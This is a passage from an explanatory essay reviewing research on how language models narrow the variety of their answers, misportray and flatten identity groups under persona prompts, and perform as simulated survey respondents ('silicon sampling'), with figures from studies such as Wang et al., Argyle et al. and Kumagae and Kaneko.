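GPT-4o could match the requested percentages within one response but not across many separate calls. Jang, Kim and Lee tried eight prompts that asked for a single answer, including some that warned the model about its bias or showed it examples. The average distance from the requested percentages ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. When they asked for either a list of 20 answers in the right proportions or the percentages themselves, the average fell to 0.03.

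For the 70 to 30 target, the distance was 0.30 for a list of one answer, as before, but averaged 0.06 for lists of two. GPT-4o also put the answers in nearly the same order every time, so it was reproducing the proportions rather than drawing 20 answers at random. The base version of Llama could write such lists too, with distances of 0.17 or less. Post-training had kept the ability to describe a distribution but made individual answers less varied.

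Repeating percentages from the prompt is easy, so the researchers also used 100 OpinionQA questions, for which the model had to estimate the public's answers itself. In the first method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, described in the prompts by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. In the second, it estimated the percentages directly in a single call, and the distance was 0.22.

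The simulated people's answers hardly varied. Jang, Kim and Lee repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the answer never changed. Many real people who share the same six characteristics disagree with each other, though any one of them might give the same answer every time. Describing the actual respondents to each question instead of a general sample did not help, and the distance was 0.48. Varying the wording and the order of the answer options reduced it to 0.36.

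*BehaviorBench* (2026) also found, across nine tasks from behavioural science, that models tended to describe a population more accurately than they simulated its members. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will report that figure correctly, but its own probabilities for heads and tails do not match it.

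A distance of 0.22 still means that more than a fifth of the answers would have to change. A description contains whatever the model has learned about a population, including the model's mistakes. Researchers cannot check the description for people whom nobody has surveyed.

The claim that instruction-tuned models "cannot" sample is also too strong for some newer ones. When Jang, Kim and Lee repeated the 70 to 30 test on other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the majority answer every time, but GPT-5.4 gave it in 77% of calls. When choosing a number from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 still picked the same one in 46% of calls, though each should have appeared in 20%. The comparisons with base models covered only small models, with 7 or 8 billion adjustable values, because closely matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models are harder to find at larger sizes. Each stage of OLMo 2 builds on the one before,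 so its figures do not show what preference training or rewards would do alone.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can get more varied text by asking a model for a distribution of responses. Zhang and colleagues propose prompts that request, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. They reason that a narrowed model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

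"Verbalized Sampling" tested prompts that ask a model for several responses and the probability of each. Across poems, stories and jokes, these prompts made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one piece at a time. In a test on poems with Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary prompts kept 24% of the base model's variety after preference training, while the new prompts kept 67%.

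*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers in a list worked about as well as also asking for their probabilities, so the probabilities may not be what makes the difference. On simple questions with many correct answers, lists of up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct answers without probabilities and 87% with them. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. A teacher who needs twenty different patient cases would therefore probably do better to request all twenty together than to send the same request twenty times.

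More varied answers may still be unrepresentative. When Zhang and colleagues had models name a US state, ordinary prompts mostly produced a few, such as California and Texas. The new prompts produced a spread closer to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Those frequencies reflect how often people write about each state, which may not match how many people live there. Such prompts can recover some of what post-training removed, but not experiences that were missing from the training text.

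### Similar answers from different models

Different companies' models can also give similar responses, so using several may add few voices. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on what real chatbot users had asked. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 for identical text. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

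Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. But two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs, like a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original responses scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than in the comparison with unrelated requests.

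Models converge on certain ideas. In the new study, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 81% of the metaphors mentioned a river. But human writers might do much the same, because people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them, and left them out.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares models with people. On standard creativity tests, different models' responses resembled each other much more than different people's did, even after the researchers allowed for the structure of the answers. This is better evidence that models have a narrower range than people, at least on such tests. The cause is less clear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from each other's models, but they did not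 test either explanation.

### Which faults better text could cure

More representative training text should help most where a model's output already follows the text it was trained on. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that open models' training data leaned politically left, and that the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' own. Most base models already showed this correlation, and it persisted through post-training. This is the pattern one would expect if the text caused the lean, though a correlation does not prove that it did. Text from people who now write little should also improve a model's descriptions of what they think.

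If developers added British text only to the pretraining data, later training would still favor American English, so they would have to rebalance their post-training data as well. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted American and British forms of the same words and found that the American ones were more common in all six collections of pretraining text and all 21 post-training datasets it examined. American forms made up 76% of those counted in the post-training data overall, and 87% in the part about safety preferences.

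GPT-4o missed the 70 to 30 target even with the right percentages in its prompt, so better training text would not have fixed that failure. It also would not stop preference training from turning an accurate 70 to 30 split into 84 to 16. Both problems need different training methods. If each answer is rewarded separately, a model does best by repeating the one with the highest reward, so Jang, Kim and Lee suggest rewarding groups of answers for having the right spread. They did not test this, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on example answers can bring both overly uniform and overly varied models closer to the target.

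## Text by members of a group and text about them

A persona prompt, such as "You are a blind woman," tells a model to answer as a person with stated characteristics instead of giving its default answer. The model may then continue what blind people have written or what sighted people have written about them, because its training text contains both and the two are rarely labeled.

Suppose the members of a group write 1% of all passages and mention their identity in 5% of them, while everyone else mentions the group in 0.1% of theirs. Out of 100,000 passages, members name the group in 50 of their 1,000 and outsiders name it in 99 of their 99,000, so outsiders write about two thirds of the passages that name it. The model can't learn what goes with that name from the members' other 950 passages, which are about things like recipes, football or rent. The 50 are also unusual, because their writers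 had a reason to mention their identity.

A complaint about the lambing season is better evidence that a farmer wrote the text than the word "farmer" is, because anyone can write about farmers. A first-person phrase such as "I lost my sight at nine" is likewise better evidence of a blind writer than the word "blind" is, although novelists write sentences like that too.

### Misportrayal and flattening

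Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that persona prompts distort groups in two ways. Misportrayal means describing a group as outsiders see it when asked to speak as one of its members. The argument for expecting it runs as follows:

1. Web text rarely comes with a record of its author's race, gender or disability.
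2. When a text does name such an identity, an outsider is at least as likely as a member to have written it.
3. A model learns what to associate with the name from the text that contains it.
4. Therefore a model that is told to speak as a member will tend to write what outsiders say about the group.

Flattening means making the members of a group more alike than they are. The argument for it is shorter:

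1. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the likeliest text.
2. Members of a group disagree, and some of their answers are less common than others.
3. Therefore many answers from the model will vary less than answers from the same number of members.

A model that gave one real member's answer every time would flatten the group without misportraying it, while one that gave a hundred different outsiders' guesses would misportray the group without flattening it. Misportrayal does harm by continuing an old practice of speaking for people who could speak for themselves. For example, relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wish for accommodation and less stigma received less attention. Flattening does harm by hiding differences within a group, such as those between the lives of Black women and White women.

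The argument that models misportray groups is stronger than the argument that they flatten them. Training on text alone roughly preserves the frequency of minority answers, so it should not flatten a group by itself. Post-training can flatten a group, and all four models that Wang and colleagues tested had some form of it. They included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to show that the problems also arise without training in caution, but its developer had still trained it on example answers, which alone can narrow the range of a model's answers.

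### Comparing models with members and outsiders

To test both claims, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The researchers then collected 100 answers per identity from each of four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna, telling the model to "Speak from the perspective of" someone with that identity "living in America". They ran the models in mid-2023, so all four are now old.

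Everyone answered in their own words. One question was what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Two more were about political opinions, on subjects where the groups being compared differed most in surveys. The race and gender comparisons also included tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The researchers deleted phrases that revealed the identity and then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. One of their six measures used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. For every model answer, they found the most similar answer from a member and from an outsider, and compared the two distances. Other measures counted shared words or compared positions on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons per question. The table shows in how many of these the model's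 answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'. It covers the five identities for which this was true of more than half the comparisons on at least one kind of question.

| Identity | What life is like (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | half or fewer | 27 |
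| Woman | half or fewer | 26 |

When GPT-4 gave an opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of the crowds at the border. A sighted person might well imagine that blindness affects views on immigration in this way. The result for White people seems surprising because models' default ratings of other people's writing tend to match White raters best. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom remark on their own race, so text containing the words "White person" often comes from people who aren't White. This fits the argument well. If it is right, the label will fail to produce what members of a group would say even when they wrote much of the training text.

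The models did not misportray groups when judging offensive messages. People in different groups gave similar answers to these tasks, and the models also gave similar answers whichever identity the prompt named.

Two problems weaken the evidence on misportrayal. For many identities, members' answers did not differ significantly from those of outsiders imitating them, so it matters little which of the two a model resembles. The differences between members and outsiders were clearest for Black people and Black women, but the table includes neither group.

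Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that none of the women answering for themselves had used one, but 8 of the outsiders imitating women had. For non-binary people, the figures were 2 members and 6 outsiders. These answers stayed in the data. Many of the models' answers could be closest to the few that outsiders produced with a chatbot, so the measures based on the closest answer may exaggerate misportrayal for these two groups. The researchers did not estimate chatbot use for White people or people with impaired vision.

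The evidence for flattening is much more consistent. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than members did, by nearly every measure. The 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points on the scale. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often described the same difficulty, that others ignored their pronouns. The human answers included one from a person who uses both "he" and "they", and another about who "qualifies" as non-binary according to other people.

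### Names and temperature as remedies

An author's name appears beside a text far more often than the author's race does. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced "a Black man" in their prompts with "Darnell Pierre" or "DeShawn Washington", and did the same for Black women, White men and White women. Except when Llama 2 answered as a Black man, the names usually brought answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups had written, though differences remained. Names helped less for White people. They don't help with impaired vision, and help little with non-binary people, because a name doesn't reveal either.

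Raising the temperature did not prevent flattening. GPT-4's answers had as many unusual words as people's only at a temperature of 1.4, when they were partly nonsense, and even then they varied less in meaning than the members' answers did.

Some users add identities to prompts only to get a range of ideas, for example when testing a product. Wang and colleagues warn that this treats race or gender as a fixed essence that makes people think differently. They also found it unnecessary, because on three brainstorming questions all four models gave their widest range of answers when prompts did not mention race, gender, age or disability. Short invented biographies, with details such as a pet's name, worked best for three of the models, and star signs and personality types did well for the fourth.

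### Generated posts about disability

The disability rights movement uses the term "inspiration porn" for stories that present disabled people mainly to uplift everyone else. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) tested whether models write this way when speaking as disabled people.

One study collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums, on disability in general, blindness, deafness, autism, cerebral palsy and depression. A language model first removed posts that appeared to be by relatives, doctors and others, and three people then checked the rest. For comparison, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral each wrote 360 social media posts as a person with one of these conditions or with "a disability". Only one of the six writing tasks was about living with the condition. The others included describing the day's activities and posting a question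 to the community.

Software classified 53% of the real posts as negative in tone and at least 96% of each model's posts as positive. A second program found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the real posts, 4% of Gemini's, one of Mixtral's posts and none of GPT-4o mini's, even though a sixth of each model's posts were supposed to come from a person with depression. The depression forum, which supplied 204 of the real posts, cannot alone account for the difference. Even if the program found these signs in all 204, it also found them in more than a third of the posts from the other forums.

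The vocabulary differed in the same direction. Words that distinguished the generated posts included "community", "journey", "unique" and "grateful", while words that distinguished the real posts included "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money". Bombieri and colleagues describe a common plot in the generated posts, in which a challenge leads to growth and then acceptance. Gemini's text written as an autistic person included the phrase "unique perspectives and talents". A real user of the autism forum wrote "I keep shutting down emotionally" without drawing a lesson from it.

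However, reporting bias probably makes the real posts gloomier than the average day of the people who wrote them. Many people come to these forums because something has gone wrong, and "advice" and "vent" were among the words that distinguished their posts, whereas the prompts asked the models to introduce themselves. A disabled person introducing herself on a professional network might sound more like the models. Still, these differences can hardly explain why a model writing as somebody with depression never sounds depressed.

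Part of the cheerfulness has nothing to do with disability, since nearly all of the 1,080 posts the models wrote as simply "a person" were positive too. Those posts described hikes, delicious dinners and productive mornings, usually without any story of personal growth. The posts written as disabled people were mostly about being disabled. They mentioned careers and entertainment less than the "person" posts did, and had more words associated with sadness and fewer associated with joy.

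Bombieri and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the relentless optimism because it penalises text that might offend. They suspect that the association with sadness comes from web text. They did not test base models, which would have helped separate the two causes. If they are right about post-training, a model can produce an outsider's picture of disability without copying it from outsiders' writing.

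### How the wording of a persona prompt changes the portrait

A model may still concentrate on the label when the prompt gives more detail. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 126 Americans six questions, such as what they value and what they do on an average day. The researchers then gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, with prompts based on the same people. Some prompts stated only the person's race, and others added age and gender, or a full profile that included occupation and relationship status.

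The most distinctive words in the human answers were much the same for every racial group, and included "people", "work", "like" and "family". The models' answers relied on words such as "heritage" and "vibrant", as well as "resilience" for Black people and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) for Hispanic people. Race stayed prominent in the models' answers even when the prompt included the full profile. This is consistent with a model learning about each group from passages that name it, since people describing an average day seldom mention their race. But the comparison slightly favours the humans, because they were not reminded of their race, while the models' prompts said it was relevant.

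Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of writing a persona prompt. They combined three ways of giving the model its role with three ways of indicating who the person was:

- The prompt told the model that it was the person, asked it to think of such a person, or opened with an interview in which the person had already stated their race and gender.
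- It indicated the identity with a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", with labelled categories as on a form, or only with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

Lutz and colleagues had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups, each combining one of five races or ethnicities with one of three genders. They counted the words that a model used significantly more often for a group than for White people or men. Prompts that used names or an interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models, and generally made the descriptions more varied. Descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people were the most stereotyped and least varied overall.

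Wording could have an extreme effect. When asked in English to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in another language, compared with none in the interview format.

However, fewer stereotyped words do not show that a model represents a group better. When a prompt gives only a surname, the person's background may simply affect the model's answers less. Results on 100 of the OpinionQA survey questions suggest that this is part of the explanation. For the best of the five models, OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from the real group's answers was 0.14 with names, whatever the format, and also 0.14 when the prompt stated the identity directly. Stating the identity in an interview reduced the distance slightly, to 0.12. Two of the larger models did worse than random answers would have, and Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option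 in 88% of cases.

Names can also mislead a model. Some surnames common among Black Americans, such as Jeanbaptiste, led to descriptions of people living in Paris.

Including an identity in the prompt may change a model's wording much more than its opinions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a person's entire demographic description changed a model's survey answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real views. Race had the weakest and least stable effect. A reader who sees "heritage" and "abuela" in an answer could easily assume that the opinion has changed too.

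### Social class in generated writing

A prompt can also contain a person's own writing instead of a label. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026). They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each of 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube video captions to complete. In one prompt they asked only for a completion, in another they asked the model to keep the same style, and in a third they also stated that the writer had a lower or upper socioeconomic status. They then compared the completions with the rest of the original texts, using 94 features such as word length, pronouns and sentence structure.

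Given only a person's own words, the models adapted their style a little. Asking them to keep the style made hardly any difference. Naming the social class made the two groups' completions differ more, but often by too much or in the wrong direction. On Reddit, upper-class writers used slightly longer words than lower-class writers. All four models exaggerated this difference when the prompt named the class, using even shorter words for the lower class and even longer ones for the upper class. The real upper-class posts were also shorter, but Mistral and Qwen wrote more for the upper class and less for the lower.

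By a standard formula that estimates the school grade needed to read a text, the lower-class posts scored 7.04 and the upper-class posts 7.18. A model that writes very simply when imitating working people will exaggerate this small difference.

Bassignana and colleagues gave one model, Gemma 3, extracts of between 20 and 80 words, and the longer extracts brought its style only slightly closer to the original. At 80 words it matched upper-class writers somewhat better than lower-class ones, but this is weak evidence of a bias because it comes from a single model.

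The study also defines class roughly, inferring lower status from activity in forums about poverty and frugality, and upper status from an interest in hobbies such as golf and sailing. Many golfers are not rich, and people of any income may write differently about debt than about boats. The study is therefore less informative about class, but its completions can still show that adding a label exaggerated the differences between two sets of real writers.

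### Better prompts, human mistakes and authentic voices

People who use persona prompts can blame these faults on poor prompts. Names and interviews do reduce stereotyped wording, and a more ambitious method gives the model a whole life story. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, distinguish shallow binding, where a model answers as outsiders believe a member would, from deep binding, where it answers as a member really would. They had base models invent 40,000 people by answering open-ended interview questions, while another model rejected replies that contradicted earlier ones. They then surveyed these invented people, whose life stories averaged about 2,500 tokens.

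The test suits the problem well because it uses questions on which insiders and outsiders clearly disagree, such as how moral or intelligent Democrats and Republicans are. In the human survey, a party's ratings from its own supporters and from the other side differed by about 2.2 standard deviations. In the best case, the long life stories brought the answers 87% closer to the human ones than earlier methods did. But the test covered American political parties, about which both sides write constantly, so it doesn't show that the method would work for blind people, whose own writing may be much scarcer. A base model also generated the fictional life stories, so they could repeat any misconceptions it had learned about a group.

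Another reply is that people also misdescribe groups they don't belong to, which is true. Surveys used by Kang, Moon and colleagues show that American partisans overestimate how willing the other side is to undermine democracy and how extremely the other side judges them. A model that did no worse than a well-meaning outsider might be acceptable for an early draft of a questionnaire.

But the models did worse than outsiders in one respect. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that the models' answers varied more with the identity given in the prompt than did the answers of people imitating those identities. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten invented users written by AI with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little experience of the task. Participants found the AI's characters clearer and more consistent, but more positive and more stereotypical.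 Even when a model does as well as an outsider, a researcher who uses it still hasn't heard from members of the group.

The hardest objection to this standard is that no group has a single authentic voice against which to check a model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, interviewed 12 users of AI companions who had tried characters with a racial identity. The users disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that some disabled people may like a story about resilience that others find insulting.

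This objection applies to any study that treats the average member as the true one. It applies less to a study that compares a model's answer with the closest member's, because the model can do well by resembling any of the hundred people who replied. It also makes flattening a more serious problem, because giving every member the same story leaves out more when the members differ more. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a philosophical paper, therefore recommends comparing the spread of answers within a group and the reasons people give, as well as the average choice. By that standard, a model asked to speak as a hundred blind people should sometimes produce a person who resents other blind people, as one of the Reddit writers did at school, and often one who talks about something else.

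## Simulated survey respondents as stand-ins for a population

Silicon sampling replaces the people in a survey with a language model prompted to answer as different people. A pollster might write 1,000 persona prompts that together match the census in age, sex, race, education and region, collect one answer to each, and report the results as though 1,000 people had replied. The main attraction is cost, because human surveys are expensive and response rates keep falling. The method could also make up for the skew in who writes the training text, since a researcher can include personas of farmers or care workers in proportion to their share of the population. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found 75 research papers posted online between January 2023 and mid-2026 that made substantial use of the method.

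### Weighting personas like a survey

Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon sampling in 2023, partly as an answer to this skew. They accepted that internet users do not represent the public, but argued that a model has many biases, which correspond to different kinds of people, and that a suitable prompt can select among them. They defined algorithmic fidelity as how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in a range of human groups.

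Their method replaces the model's own weights on different kinds of authors with weights from a representative survey:

*p*(answer) = Σ *p*(group in the population) × *p*(answer | persona prompt for that group)

In the earlier example of groups A and B, 62% of the model's answers were yes because A had written most of the text. A silicon sample with 20 personas from A for every 80 from B gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38% yes, which matches the population.

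This only works if the model answers as members of B would. If 45% of B's writers would say yes, compared with 30% of B as a whole, the silicon sample gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 50%. The groups now have the right shares, but the error within B remains, and adding more personas doesn't remove it.

Argyle and colleagues tested the method on American politics with GPT-3, which was then a base model. In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, writing as people who had done the same task in an earlier survey. Judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. In another test, it received a short first-person profile of each respondent to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and completed a sentence about how that person had voted.

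| Election | Respondents who voted Republican | GPT-3's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

GPT-3's predictions for individuals had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with their reported votes. In a third test, the model predicted one of a person's 12 survey answers from the other 11. The strength of the association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.026 on average between the model's data and the human data. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could use silicon samples to explore ideas about US politics before paying for human respondents.

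Voting was a favourable test because the profiles included each person's party and ideology, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for it. The predictions were worst for people who leaned towards neither party. The test was also favourable because people write a great deal about American elections.

### Too little variety and unstable results

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They simulated each of 7,530 ANES respondents 30 times and asked how warmly the person felt, from 0 to 100, towards 16 groups such as Muslims, immigrants and liberals. The average ratings were in roughly the right order, but the simulated people disagreed with each other less than real respondents did and exaggerated partisan hostility. When the researchers divided respondents by race and party, the simulated ratings of parties and ideological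 groups were often off by 10 to 20 points.

Too little variety in a silicon sample's answers can mislead a researcher who uses it to plan a study. Suppose the researcher wants to check whether partisans' preference for their own side has grown since 2012. In the human data, it had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of 31.4. ChatGPT's answers showed growth of 12.5 points and a standard deviation of 16.1. The number of people needed depends on the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the growth. For a 99% chance of detecting the change, the researcher would need to survey 33 people based on ChatGPT's figures and about 300 based on the human figures.

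The silicon sample did worse at reproducing how opinions vary with characteristics such as age and education, which social scientists often want to know. Bisbee and colleagues estimated many such relationships in both datasets. The two estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those they pointed in opposite directions. When the researchers repeated a prompt in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, it gave less extreme ratings than it had in April.

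GPT-3.5 Turbo had been through post-training and GPT-3 had not, which may explain some of the lost variety. But the two studies also asked different questions, so comparing them cannot settle whether it does. Newer models still have the other problems. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found the models weak on subgroups and severely sensitive to prompt wording. Members of the team that proposed silicon sampling now also stress validation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, urge researchers to stay focused on what they can infer about real people from a model's output.

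### Four levels of agreement

A simulated sample can agree with real people in several ways, and researchers who test different ones may reach opposite conclusions about the same sample:

1. One person's answer: the simulated version of a person gives the answer that this person gave.
2. The spread of answers to one question: the right share of the sample chooses each option.
3. Correlations between questions: people who agree with one statement agree with another as often as they should.
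4. Whole respondents: each real person's full set of answers has a close match in the sample, and each simulated set resembles a real person's.

The table shows three imaginary samples of eight respondents who answer three yes-or-no questions. "YNN" means yes to the first question and no to the other two. The accuracy figures for samples B and C assume that a researcher pairs simulated and real people at random.

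| | Real people | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of answers | 5 YYY, 1 YNN, 1 NYN, 1 NNY | 8 YYY | 6 YYY, 2 NNN | 4 YYY, 1 YYN, 1 YNY, 1 NYY, 1 NNN |
| Individual answers right | | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Yes to any one question | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Yes to both of any two questions | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Simulated people who match nobody real | | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
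| Real people who match nobody simulated | | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Sample A gets the most individual answers right because it always gives the majority answer, but it has no spread. Sample B has the correct spread for every question but the wrong correlations, because anyone who says yes once says yes every time. Sample C has the correct distribution of answers for every question and every pair of questions, but half its members give a combination of answers that no real person gave, and no one in the sample answers like the three real people who said yes only once.

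### Recent tests of spread and correlation

Lam and colleagues had a much newer model, GPT-5.4, simulate the 2,012 people in Singapore's part of the World Values Survey. They described each person by 14 characteristics, including age, religion, ethnicity and job, and ran each simulation 30 times. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as divorce, theft and tax evasion can be justified.

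Simulated respondents gave exactly the same answer as their real counterparts about 40% of the time. On the immigration questions, which had three options, random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The average simulated answer to a question typically differed from the real average by about 0.4 standard deviations, which the researchers call moderately faithful.

The model reproduced the spread of answers much less well. On average, the simulated answers had only 23% to 24% of the human standard deviation, depending on how the researchers presented the questions. Lam and colleagues also call this the share of variance, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a question with 24% of the human standard deviation has only about 6% of the human variance. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), Singaporeans gave benefits fraud an average of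 2.5, while essentially all of the 60,360 simulated respondents gave it 1. The simulated spread was closest to the human spread on homosexuality, with about 70% of the human standard deviation.

The simulated samples also reproduced the correlations between questions poorly. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, then checked whether the same pairs were strongly associated in the real and simulated data. A perfect match would score 1, and a fresh sample drawn from the real respondents scored at least 0.998. The simulated samples scored 0.28 to 0.42 on immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 on morality.

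The study mainly compared asking every question in one long prompt with asking a few at a time. The single prompt cost half as much and gave results that were about as good or slightly better. Splitting up the questions therefore does not seem to explain why silicon samples are so uniform.

In Taiwan, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much more variety in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. They gave three open models a person's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 respondents at a time and had it predict the remaining respondents' answers.

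| Method | Exact answers right | Share of human standard deviation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% | |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 84% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 67% |

Two of the three language models kept more variety than the random forest, so a narrow spread is not unique to language models. Any method that makes its best guess about each person tends to leave out unlikely answers. But the random forest was trained to guess accurately, and a researcher who wanted a realistic spread could draw answers from its probabilities instead.

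The prompts in Taiwan also contained far more human data than those in Singapore. Besides the 28 answers, they included the percentage of the population that chose each option, which probably helped the models vary their replies. But varied answers can still be inaccurate. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, two of the models gave more varied answers than real people did. Across the three models, only 23% of the answers to this question were right, compared with 56% for the random forest.

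### The respondent coverage gap

Tests of spread and correlation cannot detect the problem with sample C, whose simulated respondents give plausible answers in combinations that no real person gives. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, October 2026) proposed a measure of this problem called the respondent coverage gap.

They treat a respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, from 0 for identical answers to 1 for opposite ones. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated respondent, and they record the distance within which 95% of real people have such a neighbour. They then divide this by the same distance among real people:

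coverage gap = *d*₉₅(real people → simulated people) / *d*₉₅(real people → other real people)

Suppose 95% of real people have another real person within a distance of 0.20, but 95% have a simulated person only within 0.25. The coverage gap is then 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample of the same size would.

Kumagae and Kaneko sorted US respondents to the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES into several hundred overlapping groups, such as women aged 30 to 39, and had six models simulate 100 members of each group. The models were GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and four open models with between 9 and 70 billion parameters. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt.

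They also built simpler samples from the human data. For one, they drew each answer independently, in proportion to how often real members of the group gave it, which can produce combinations such as an atheist who prays every day. For another, they used a Gaussian copula, which also accounts for the correlations between pairs of questions.

| Source of the sample | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, ANES |
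|---|---|---|
| Different real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Answers drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models with the spread of answers corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws. This comparison favours the draws, because they used the real answers of the people they were scored on, while the models received only those people's characteristics. A researcher who already had those answers would not need a simulation. In the last row, which is more informative, Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human spread on each question. The models then did slightly better than the independent draws but still worse than the copula. The models' answers therefore reflect something about which opinions go together, but less than a table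 of correlations does.

The models failed in different ways. Gemini Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 produced respondents who were close to typical people but none who matched the unusual ones, which is similar to the flattening of identity groups. On the ANES, the other three models produced many respondents unlike anyone in the human sample.

Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on a subset of the World Values Survey groups, while independent draws reached 1.00. If the trend continued, those models would need at least 500,000 respondents per group to reach 1.00.

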